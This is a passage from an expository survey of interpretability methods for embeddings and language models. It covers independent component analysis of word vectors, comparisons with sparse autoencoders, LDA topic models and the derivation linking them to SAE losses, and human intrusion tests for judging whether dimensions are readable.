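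Their larger experiment used 22 million words of e-books from Project Gutenberg, 10,000 target words, and the frequent words directly before and after them. They compared the components with 58 word categories from the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which linguists had labelled every word. For each pair of categories, such as adjectives and base-form verbs, they searched for the two components that came closest to giving each category its own axis, and averaged the results over all pairs. ICA separated the categories better than SVD, and both improved with more components.

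This measure tests individual axes. Honkela and colleagues point out that the full set of ICA components holds the same information as the full set of SVD dimensions, because one set is a rotation of the other. Their choice of context also affected what kind of meaning they could find. Immediate neighbours mostly reveal grammar, whereas whole documents, as used in latent semantic analysis, mostly reveal subject matter.

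### "Ferrari" as cars plus Italian

Interest in the method grew again after Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it to vectors that word2vec had already learned. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on text8, an English corpus of 17 million words, extracted 300 components and named each one after its top word. "Ferrari" has large values on [cars] and [italian], "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese], and "sushi" on [japanese] and [dishes]. Some pairs of components, such as [dishes] and [cars], have no word that scores high on both.

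Yamagiwa and colleagues measured readability with an automatic version of the word intrusion test, without human judges. The test adds an outsider word to an axis's top five words. The score is the outsider's distance from the top words divided by the top words' distance from each other, so a score of 1 means that the outsider doesn't stand out. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26 and principal component analysis (PCA) 1.13. On centred data, PCA finds the same axes as SVD. On whitened data, varimax maximizes the sum of the kurtoses and is closely related to ICA, so the gap between their scores probably comes from how the two methods treat extreme values.

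They also kept only the few largest values of each word's vector and set the rest to zero. ICA vectors lost less performance than the alternatives, on average, over 14 analogy tasks and six word-similarity tasks. Unlike a plain rotation, ICA changes the cosines between word vectors, because its whitening step stretches the space.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, breaks cosine similarity down into the contribution of each axis. In whitened GloVe vectors, the cosine of "ultraviolet" and "light" is 0.485. The two words have values of 0.535 and 0.554 on an axis the researchers call [spectrum], and the product, 0.296, is 61 percent of the total. PCA gives the same total but spreads it over many axes with no clear meaning. "Light" also has a value of 0.230 on [boxing], presumably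 from weight classes, so ICA can separate some of the senses that a single vector mixes.

The same example shows that these vectors are not truly sparse. The value of "ultraviolet" on [spectrum] is nine times the standard deviation expected for a word with no particular relation to an axis, which is about 0.058. But most of its other values are small background noise around zero, not exact zeros.

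### Do other languages and models share the axes?

Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words in each. They then used a dictionary to pair each English axis with the most correlated axis in each other language. The best-matched axes concerned first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. PCA axes matched much less well.

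They call this structure universal, but their translation test suggests a weaker conclusion. After matching the axes, they looked up the nearest foreign word to each English word and counted how often it was a correct translation. On separately trained vectors, averaged over five languages, 19 percent of the translations were correct with ICA, 1 percent with PCA, and 85 percent with a rotation fitted to known translations. ICA matched the fitted rotation only after they distorted each language's vectors with a random rotation and stretching, which cut the fitted rotation's accuracy to 19 percent. The distortion left ICA's accuracy almost unchanged, as the theory predicts, because $A$ can absorb any invertible matrix. Languages do seem to share many axes, but the shared axes are too few, or match too loosely, to translate words reliably.

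Matches also appeared between English word vectors and activations from the language model BERT, and between word vectors and five image models. One image model had been trained on captions, so a match with word vectors was expected, but at least two of the others also matched well. In 2024, Yamagiwa and colleagues found more than 100 axes common to GloVe and four language models, including GPT-2.

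### The components are not really independent

The obvious objection to ICA is that properties of words depend on each other. For example, a word about beer is more likely than a random word to be about food. ICA makes its components only as independent as one matrix allows, and Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, noted that in practice the components are often "not at all independent".

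Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains in word2vec vectors. For two components they averaged the product of the squared values over all $n$ words:

$$E(S_i^2 S_j^2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_{t,i}^2\, S_{t,j}^2$$

Independent components with a variance of one give a value of 1. A higher value means the two components tend to be large in magnitude for the same words, regardless of sign. In the four-point example, the value is 0 on the rescaled original axes because every point has one coordinate equal to zero. For [dishes] and [beer], it is 1.93. For [dishes] and a component whose top words include "statesman" and "astronomer", it is 0.99. For the DNA and acids components, it is 2.32, mainly because words such as "ribose" belong to both.

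To check this more widely, Oyama and colleagues tested 100 components with the language model GPT-4o mini. They gave it each component's top words, along with words from its most dependent partner and from a weakly dependent one. The model picked the most dependent partner as closer in meaning 69 percent of the time and the weakly dependent one 27 percent. With the fifth most dependent partner instead, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 percent. They also drew a tree by joining the most dependent components. In it, [greek] is next to [goddess], and [spacecraft], [aircraft] and [ship] form a group.

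The remaining dependence is therefore mostly meaningful, and people can still interpret the axes. But it weakens the theoretical argument for them, because Comon's theorem covers data that fit the model, and word vectors fit it only roughly. Hyvärinen argues that ICA often works well even when the components are far from independent, so researchers should test whether a component reflects something real in the data instead of testing its independence. They can do this, for example, by repeating the analysis or by using separate data sets.

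### ICA and sparse autoencoders

Like a rotation, ICA finds at most as many directions as the word vectors have dimensions. If it keeps them all, $AS$ reproduces $X$ exactly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a much larger dictionary, but it only approximates the vectors.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used ICA as a baseline for one of the first SAEs trained on a language model. They had a language model describe each feature from examples and scored how well the description predicted the feature's activations elsewhere. The SAE, with twice as many features as dimensions, scored far higher than ICA in the early layers of a small model, about the same in layer 4, and barely higher in the last layer. Because ICA converged slowly, they fitted it on less data than the SAE.

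Later, some researchers borrowed ICA from brain imaging, where it identifies regions that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to find groups of neurons that are active together in language models, rather than directions with nameable meanings. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses such groups to decide which parts of a model to keep when shrinking it, and *FNF* (2026) uses them as a fingerprint to identify a model's family.

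Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, returned to readable directions and argued that earlier comparisons had used a version of ICA poorly suited to language models. A few activations are extremely long, and a few components never settle, which makes standard software reject the whole layer. Liu and Han divided each activation by its length and accepted a layer once 95 percent of its components had settled, or else halved the number of components and tried again. Even without halving, these changes raised the number of usable layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12. They needed one million activations per layer, whereas Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2 were each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

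Experts then inspected 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and labelled 127 of them with high confidence. Another expert tested these labels on new sentences and found that 121 were supported and the other 6 were partly supported. One component is strongly active on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" but hardly active when "through" replaces it. Another is active on advice about video games, but not on sentences of the same form about dinner or office work. The experts labelled only ICA components, so nobody knows how many SAE features or random directions would have passed the same inspection.

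In a language model, ICA can also track a word's meaning through a text. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph with four uses of "bank". Before the first layer, all four have the same components, including one for banks and mortgages. In later layers, the "grassy bank" by a river gains components for water and for sitting. The last use, "a bank of earth", still has components for finance, because the model computes the vector for "bank" using only the text up to that word, which doesn't include "of earth".

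Independent component analysis selects non-Gaussian directions, and the components with the highest kurtosis tended to depend on the least context, often just a single word or short phrase. Such components are easy to label from a list of examples, so high readability may partly reflect the method's bias toward simple patterns. A minority of the 150 components responded to wider context, such as a repeated section heading.

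On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, ICA was about as good as public SAEs at identifying a topic from a few components. When Liu and Han switched off a small or medium number of components, ICA was better at removing one topic without disturbing others. When they switched off more, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better, which fits their much larger dictionaries.

The two methods find partly similar directions. SAE directions are more non-Gaussian than random ones, although SAE training doesn't explicitly optimize for this, and ICA directions are more non-Gaussian still. Liu and Han searched the SAE dictionaries for the closest match to each ICA component and found a moderate match for most of them. In GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarities in their random sample ranged from 0.10 to 0.75. A poor match could mean that the SAE missed something or that ICA, which has fewer directions,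 merged several features into one. The cosine similarity alone can't distinguish these cases.

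## What is a topic model, and is a sparse autoencoder one?

Latent semantic analysis and independent component analysis (ICA) both allow negative values. A topic model describes documents with probabilities instead, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Most rotations would break these rules, which leaves much less freedom in the choice of axes.

The standard example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, defined it as a recipe for generating documents. The recipe uses $K$ topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and $\phi_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$. To generate one document:

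1. Draw its length $N$ from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts.
2. Draw its topic proportions $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K)$, which add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$.
3. For each position $n$ from 1 to $N$, draw a topic $z_n$ with probabilities $\theta$, then draw the word $w_n$ from that topic's distribution.

Suppose there are two topics and four words:

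| | film | music | money | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Budgets | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If a document has $\theta = (0.75, 0.25)$, the probability of "money" at any position is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25. A document of 40 words contains on average "film" 15 times, "music" 9 times, "money" 10 times and "tax" 6 times. Because the recipe draws a new topic for each word, one document can mix several topics, and the same word can come from different topics in different places. A single word vector for "bank" can't change with where the word appears.

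People don't write by this recipe, which ignores word order. Blei and colleagues wrote that they "make no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their use in describing distributions over words.

The Dirichlet distribution controls how evenly documents mix their topics. Its density is

$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

With two topics and both parameters equal to 1, all mixtures are equally likely, and one topic makes up more than 90 percent of the document in 20 percent of cases. This happens in 81 percent of cases when both parameters are 0.1, and in fewer than 1 in 100,000 when both are 10. A small $\alpha$ therefore makes documents sparse in the loose sense that most proportions are close to zero, though none is exactly zero.

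### Working backwards from the words

We see only the words and have to infer the topics. This would be easy if $\theta$ and $\phi$ were known. In the example, an occurrence of "money" comes from Arts with probability 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. But $\theta$ and $\phi$ are both unknown, and each depends on the other. Exact inference is NP-hard even with two topics (*E-LDA*, 2025), so no known method is fast in every case.

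Blei and colleagues used an approximation called variational inference, which alternates between estimating each document's proportions and re-estimating the topics. A common alternative, Gibbs sampling, starts with random topics for all the words and redraws them one at a time. The probability of giving an occurrence of word $w$ in document $d$ to topic $k$ is

$$P(z_n = k) \propto \frac{n_{w,k} + \eta}{n_k + V\eta}\,\left(n_{k,d} + \alpha_k\right)$$

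Here $n_{w,k}$ counts the other occurrences of $w$ in topic $k$, $n_k$ counts all the other words in that topic, and $n_{k,d}$ counts the other words of document $d$ in that topic. $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents zero probabilities. The fraction is larger for topics in which the word is common, and the bracket is larger for topics already common in the document.

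Suppose six other words in a document belong to Arts and one to Budgets, and the fractions for "money" are 0.2 in Arts and 0.4 in Budgets. With $\alpha_k = 0.1$, the two products are 0.2 × 6.1 = 1.22 and 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, so "money" goes to Arts with probability 0.73. With $\alpha_k = 10$, that probability falls to 0.42. A small $\alpha$ concentrates a document's words in a few topics.

Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles from the Associated Press. They named one topic "Education" because its top words included "school", "students" and "teachers". But the top 15 words also included "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian leaders, "Manigat" and "Namphy". A short label can hide a mixture like this in a topic or a neuron.

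### How many topics, and how many features?

The user has to choose the number of topics, $K$, in advance. In *Rethinking LDA*, Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009) increased $K$ from 25 to 100 on a set of about 1,000 patent abstracts on carbon nanotechnology. They then followed the words that had belonged to the largest of the original topics.

The result depended on the Dirichlet parameters. With the same $\alpha_k$ for every topic, the usual choice at the time, the model scattered the words over many new topics. When the model learned a separate $\alpha_k$ for each topic, some topics could be common and others rare, and 80 percent of the words ended up in seven topics. The separate parameters also let the model collect words such as "the" and "of" in a few very common topics. Wallach and colleagues concluded that, with separate parameters, choosing too many topics is less risky than choosing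 too few.

Predictive accuracy helps little in choosing the number of topics, $K$. In their best model, going from 25 to 100 topics raised the average log probability of words in new documents from −6.15 to −6.10. That is equivalent to choosing among about 446 equally likely words instead of 469.

Users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar choice when they set the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) later studied this splitting systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

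Adding some features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction. Leask and colleagues call these features novel, and most had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were missing from the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on text where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's errors were 2.52 and 2.23, a smaller gap. The remaining features mostly repeated information the smaller SAE already had, so adding them without removing their counterparts made the reconstruction worse.

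Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each along its own perpendicular direction. Six features are enough to represent every coloured shape, but a blue square activates two of them, each at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with a separate direction for blue squares needs only one active feature, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$. With nine features, the SAE can give every combination its own direction, even if colour and shape are unrelated in the data.

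Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large SAE. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein was made up of directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of these parts, a language model picked the original feature out of five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. But the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so many features probably contain information that these parts don't capture.

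Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The advice to choose too many topics rather than too few doesn't directly apply to SAEs, because a larger SAE can lose simple features as it gains combinations. The remedy of Wallach and colleagues might still be worth trying, because the standard SAE loss has one $\lambda$ for all features, much like a single $\alpha$ for all topics.

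### Deriving the SAE loss from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that the two methods share more than this practical problem. They define a continuous topic model, which generates a vector instead of a list of words. The vector $x$ is a document embedding, a single vector for a whole document, and each topic $k$ has a direction $\mu_k$. To generate one embedding:

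1. Draw topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions $N$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic $z_n$ with probabilities $\theta$, a direction $v_n$ from a Gaussian distribution centred on that topic's $\mu$, and a positive strength $r_n$ from a gamma distribution.
4. Add up all the products $r_n v_n$, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

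The contributions take the place of words. The derivation then makes three assumptions:

- **A1:** There are very many contributions, each very small. The gamma distribution has a shape parameter $g$ and a rate parameter $\tau$. As $\rho$ goes to infinity, $g$ goes to zero, and their product approaches a fixed number $\kappa$.
- **A2:** Every contribution to a topic points exactly along $\mu_k$.
- **A3:** Given $\theta$, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

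Gamma variables with the same rate add up to another gamma variable, whose shape is the sum of their shapes. Topic $k$ receives about $\rho\theta_k$ contributions of shape $g$, so under A1 its total strength follows a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$. The total over all topics, $s$, has shape $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is large, each topic's share of $s$ is close to $\theta_k$, which gives

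$$x \approx W f + \text{noise}, \qquad f = s\,\theta$$

The columns of $W$ are the topic directions. This is the decoder of an SAE without its offset, with the topics as features.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable setting of the unknowns, given the data and the prior distributions. Here it is the $s$ and $\theta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wf \rVert_2^2 + \tau s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

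With $\kappa = 1$ and every $\alpha_k = 1$, both logarithmic terms vanish. Since $s$ is the sum of the $f_k$, multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ leaves

$$\lVert x - Wf \rVert_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\tau \sum_k f_k$$

This is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\tau$. The penalty should be high if the embeddings are noisy or if strengths are usually small.

### How far the derivation reaches

The derivation replaces each topic's share with $\theta_k$, which is accurate only when $\kappa$ is large, but then sets $\kappa$ to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, a document that should be half one topic and half another would get more than 90 percent of its strength from one of them in 41 percent of cases. With $\kappa = 100$, the shares would have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points around one half.

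We can repair much of this by finding the most probable $f$, which is the quantity an SAE computes, instead of the most probable $s$ and $\theta$. This changes the result because the most probable value of a continuous quantity depends on which variables one uses. In terms of $f$, the term in $\log s$ has the coefficient $K - \kappa$, so it vanishes if $\kappa = K$. With thousands of features, $\kappa$ is then large, and the shares of a document's main topics stay close to $\theta$.

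But in this version, each $f_k$ has its own exponential distribution, with small values more likely than large ones. Statisticians have known since the 1990s that a penalty on the sum of absolute values corresponds to a prior of this kind. The loss is not specific to topics, because it would be the same if the directions stood for spelling patterns or for voices in a room.

The prior isn't sparse either. LDA gets documents with few topics from an $\alpha$ below 1, whereas the SAE loss requires $\alpha = 1$. Girrbach and Akata's main experiments use 3,072 features. With that many topics, a document drawn from this prior would mix all of them, and its largest topic would make up 0.28 percent of the document on average. The zeros in an SAE's output come from estimating a single best set of activations, because the penalty often pushes some of them to zero, the lowest value allowed.

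An $\alpha$ below 1 would bring back the last logarithmic term and, in LDA, make it harder to find a document's most probable topic proportions. Sontag and Roy (2011), in *Complexity of Inference in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, showed that this problem is easy if every $\alpha_k$ is at least 1 but NP-hard if they are below 1. Girrbach and Akata give a separate derivation for TopK SAEs, in which a topic can have a strength of exactly zero, but they impose the number of active features rather than derive it from the model.

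The argument also assumes that we can choose the best $f$ separately for each embedding, whereas an SAE's encoder only approximates it. Leask and colleagues, like most researchers who study language models, train SAEs on activations for single tokens. We can treat each token as a document and apply the same formulas, but the features then need not be themes in the usual sense. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" would not be a theme, because the phrase can occur in a text on any subject.

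Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, connect the two methods in a way that suits token features better. They treat features as the words of a topic model. Because not every feature is a theme, they first have a language model remove those that are unclear or irrelevant to topics, including features for low-level grammar. They then count how often each remaining feature is strongly active in each document and run LDA on these counts, so that a topic is a distribution over features.

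### Do SAE features make good topics?

Girrbach and Akata tested their idea on five collections of text, including news articles, film reviews and tweets. They trained an SAE on the document embeddings of each collection and estimated a distribution over words for each feature. They then grouped features with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. A language model tried to pick out an intruder mixed in with five of a topic's top words, where guessing would succeed 17 percent of the time. It also rated how well the top words belong together. Diversity measures how far apart the topics are in a space of word vectors. The table gives averages over the five collections, along with the best result from eight other topic models on each measure.

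| | SAE, 50 topics | Best other, 50 topics | SAE, 500 topics | Best other, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found (%) | 54.3 | 44.6 | 40.5 | 31.8 |
| Rating (0–100) | 77.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| Diversity | 3.67 | 3.87 | 3.57 | 3.70 |

SAE topics were the most coherent on average and the second most diverse. They also had the best average coherence on three image collections, though their lead in the intruder test at 50 topics was tiny (42.6 against 42.3 percent). Several other models had more diverse topics on those image collections.

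The SAE method's advantage on text was less uniform than the averages make it look. On the Yelp restaurant reviews, a model called CombinedTM beat it in the intruder test with 50, 100, 200 and 500 topics, but fell to the level of guessing with 300. CombinedTM also beat it on one of the news collections with 200 topics or more. The SAE method's clearest strength is that it never fell to the level of guessing.

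These results provide little evidence about the derivation, because the SAE's features went through two extra steps. The second step grouped the features by the meaning of their words, which should itself make topics more coherent. Putting ICA components or random directions through the same steps would show how much the SAE contributes.

Coherent words also don't guarantee that a topic fits the documents assigned to it. When shown a document and one of its active topics, the judge called the topic relevant only 38 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the best other model. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that a feature's strength doesn't always match the importance of the topic. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the judge compared complete sets of topics for a document and usually preferred topics made of SAE features to topics made of words. The SAE topics had their largest lead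 on poems, stories and short comments about emotions.

### Themes and steering

Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that single features may be poorly suited to steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Their derivation doesn't support the second claim, because it describes how embeddings might arise, not what a language model does after someone changes an activation. If anything, $x \approx Wf$ suggests that adding $\mu_k$ should give the embedding more of topic $k$. The loss is also the same whether or not later layers respond to a direction, so its form can't show whether single features are suited to steering.

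Girrbach and Akata ran no steering experiments. They base this claim on other researchers' benchmarks, in which steering with SAE features worked poorly, so it depends on how well those results hold up.

Zheng and colleagues tried steering Gemma 2 9B with topics. They added up the directions of a topic's features, weighted by each feature's importance in the topic, and added the sum to the model's activations while it wrote. A judge then chose the text that best fitted the topic from equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts. It picked a steered text 84 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 50 percent by chance.

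Stronger steering made the writing less natural. Perplexity, which is higher when the original model finds a text less predictable, rose from 6.2 without steering to between 7.5 and 8.9 at a strength of 30, and to between 11 and 20 at a strength of 50. About 80 percent of the wins came from strengths of 30 or more. Using all of a topic's features favoured documents on that topic more than using only the top one, five or ten. This result fits Girrbach and Akata's doubts about single features, but also means a theme can be used for steering.

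## How can people test whether a dimension is readable?

People can find a theme in almost any list of words. Blei and colleagues called one topic "Education" although several of its top 15 words concerned Haiti. Until 2009, most papers on topic models either printed a few convincing topics or scored a model by how well it predicted new documents, without examining the topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) instead gave people a task with a right answer.

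Simply asking people how good a topic is can be misleading, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Many researchers ask for such ratings, usually on a three-point scale, as *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had people describe features that SAEs had found in six image models, and rate their own confidence. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions agreed least for that model, and in a separate task people were worst at predicting where in a new image its features would be active.

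### Finding the intruder

In the word intrusion test, a judge sees six words in random order. Five are the most probable words of one topic, and the sixth is an intruder from outside that topic. Most people quickly pick "apple" out of "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", but they can only guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire".

The intruder must have a low probability in the topic under test, so that it probably doesn't belong there, and a high probability in some other topic, which rules out obscure words. If the top words were "film", "actor", "stage", "theater" and "director", a judge could reject the intruder "isotherm" as a strange word without noticing that the others are about performance. "Tax" would be a fairer intruder.

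The score for topic $k$ of model $m$, called model precision, is the fraction of judges who find the intruder:

$$\mathrm{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that judge $s$ picked, and $S$ is the number of judges. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise. If six of eight judges find the intruder, the model precision is 0.75.

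A topic can have coherent words and still fit its documents badly, so Chang and colleagues added a topic intrusion test. The judge sees a document's title and first few sentences, and four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics that the model assigned the largest shares of the document. The judge has to find the fourth, which is chosen at random from the topics with small shares.

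The score for this test, the topic log odds, is an average over judges. Each judge contributes the logarithm of the share the model gave the true intruder minus the logarithm of the share it gave the topic the judge picked. If every judge finds the intruder, the score is 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.001 and a judge picks a topic with a share of 0.2, that judge contributes log(0.001/0.2), or about −5.3. The score therefore falls most when a judge picks a topic to which the model gave a large share.

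### The better predictor had the less readable topics

Chang and colleagues compared LDA with two other topic models, fitting each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) is older than LDA and makes no assumption about how documents mix their topics. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows some topics to occur together more often than others, as genetics and disease might.

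They fitted the models to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, after removing proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge. The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Eight workers completed each job of ten tasks, for 7 to 15 cents per job. The workers were instructed to consider what the words meant and to ignore grammar and spelling.

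To measure prediction, Chang and colleagues held back a fifth of the documents. The table shows the average log probability that each model gave to the words in those documents. Values closer to zero mean better prediction.

| | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 topics | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times*, 100 topics | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times*, 150 topics | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
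| Wikipedia, 50 topics | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia, 100 topics | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia, 150 topics | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

CTM has the best value in three of the six rows. Another measure is the average position of the words that actually occurred when the vocabulary is sorted by predicted probability. CTM did best on that measure five times out of six. But its topics did worst with the human judges in both intrusion tests, while LDA's topics usually did best in the word intrusion test.

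Judges easily found the intruder when it was placed among "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". But in a topic with the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic. In the topic test, the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, was easy, while the article "Book" was hard because it touches on history, science and commerce.

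Chang and colleagues also reported that models often traded readability for better prediction. They based this on little data. Each model's trend line ran through only three points, one for each number of topics. The differences in prediction were also small. CTM's largest lead over LDA, on Wikipedia with 150 topics, is equivalent to choosing among about 1,615 equally likely words instead of 1,680. Chang and colleagues also gave LDA the same parameter of 1 for every topic, although Wallach and colleagues found in the same year that separate parameters work better.

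### Were the correlated model's intruders too hard?

Chang and colleagues also noted that CTM's low scores may reflect the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the topics. Because CTM models correlations between topics, the intruder may be a top word from a closely related topic. "Gene" would be hard to spot in a topic about disease, even if that topic were coherent.

An experiment in *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) shows that this can happen. To check their judges, Morstatter and Liu built topics by hand from words that occurred almost only in sports news, or almost only in research proposals from the social sciences and humanities. They expected these topics to beat LDA's, but LDA's did better. The intruders for the handmade topics came from the same narrow field as the other words, which probably confused the judges.

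*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether intruders related in meaning to the top words make the task harder. Five philosophy students judged 330 topics from six kinds of topic model, all fitted to articles from philosophy of science journals. Each task had four top words and an intruder of similar frequency. The students did worse when the intruder was more closely related, but the correlation was weak (−0.145). After correcting for it, the best model's score fell by 1.35 percentage points and the ranking of the six stayed the same. This suggests that related intruders rarely reverse a comparison, although the six did not include CTM, the model whose score they are most likely to lower.

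The topic intrusion test should be less exposed to this problem. If CTM gives related topics large shares of the same documents, a topic with a small share should usually be unrelated. CTM's poor result on this test is therefore harder to dismiss. But the test's score, the topic log odds, barely penalizes wrong answers when topics have similar shares. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2017) showed this with a deliberately bad model, which grouped similar words into 100 coherent topics and then gave every topic nearly the same share of every document. When the intruder's share is 0.009 and the judge picks a topic with 0.011, the log odds are only −0.2, close to the best possible score. The bad model ranked first on log odds, even though judges found its intruder only 39 percent of the time on news articles, where guessing would give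 25 percent.

Their count also partly replicates the 2009 result. On news articles from the Associated Press, judges found the intruder 84 percent of the time with LDA and 64 percent with CTM. On the British National Corpus, which mixes books, journals, letters and pamphlets, the two models tied at 66 percent, so CTM's topics are not always harder to read. Together, the studies suggest that better prediction doesn't guarantee more readable topics, but they don't show that it generally makes topics less readable. The same caution applies to an SAE's reconstruction error, which also measures how well a model fits the data without anyone reading the result.

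### How much of a score is luck?

A judge who guesses finds one intruder among six words 17 percent of the time and one among five 20 percent of the time. Raw scores from different studies are therefore not comparable. A simple correction divides a score's lead over chance by the largest possible lead. With $p$ for the fraction of correct answers and $c$ for the chance level,

$$p_{\text{adj}} = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

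The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. A raw score of 60 percent becomes 0.52 with six options, 0.50 with five and 0.20 with two.

A single topic can also score well by chance. If eight judges guess independently among six words, at least half of them will find the intruder about 3 percent of the time. In a model with 100 meaningless topics, about three would reach a model precision of 0.5.

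But judges don't guess independently. Morstatter and Liu tested topics made of random words, and most scored very low, as they should. One topic, though, consisted of "maps", "resource", "visual", "manifestation" and "seem", with "can" as the intruder. The judges mostly chose "seem" or "can", so the topic scored nearly as high as a typical handmade one. Researchers can find out how often this happens by testing a set of random topics, but not by using the formula.

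Colin and colleagues found that the real chance level can also differ between models. They examined a test in which people see images that strongly activate a neuron and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32. They could still infer from the barely activating images what the neuron doesn't respond to, and so eliminate one option.

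In an earlier study by other researchers, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new chance levels, which put ResNet-50 at 23 percentage points above chance and ViT-B/32 at 27, and concluded that the ranking reverses. But if we also divide by the largest possible lead over chance, as in the formula above, both networks score just under 0.6, so the reversal depends on the kind of correction. ResNet-50's original three-point lead disappears with either correction, so a study that compares models should measure chance for each of them.

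### What the top words leave out

Word intrusion tests only a topic's top few words, so a good score supports a label only for those words. The "Education" topic would probably pass, because the Haitian names come after its top five words. Similarly, words with moderate values on a dimension of a word vector may follow a different pattern from the words with the highest values.

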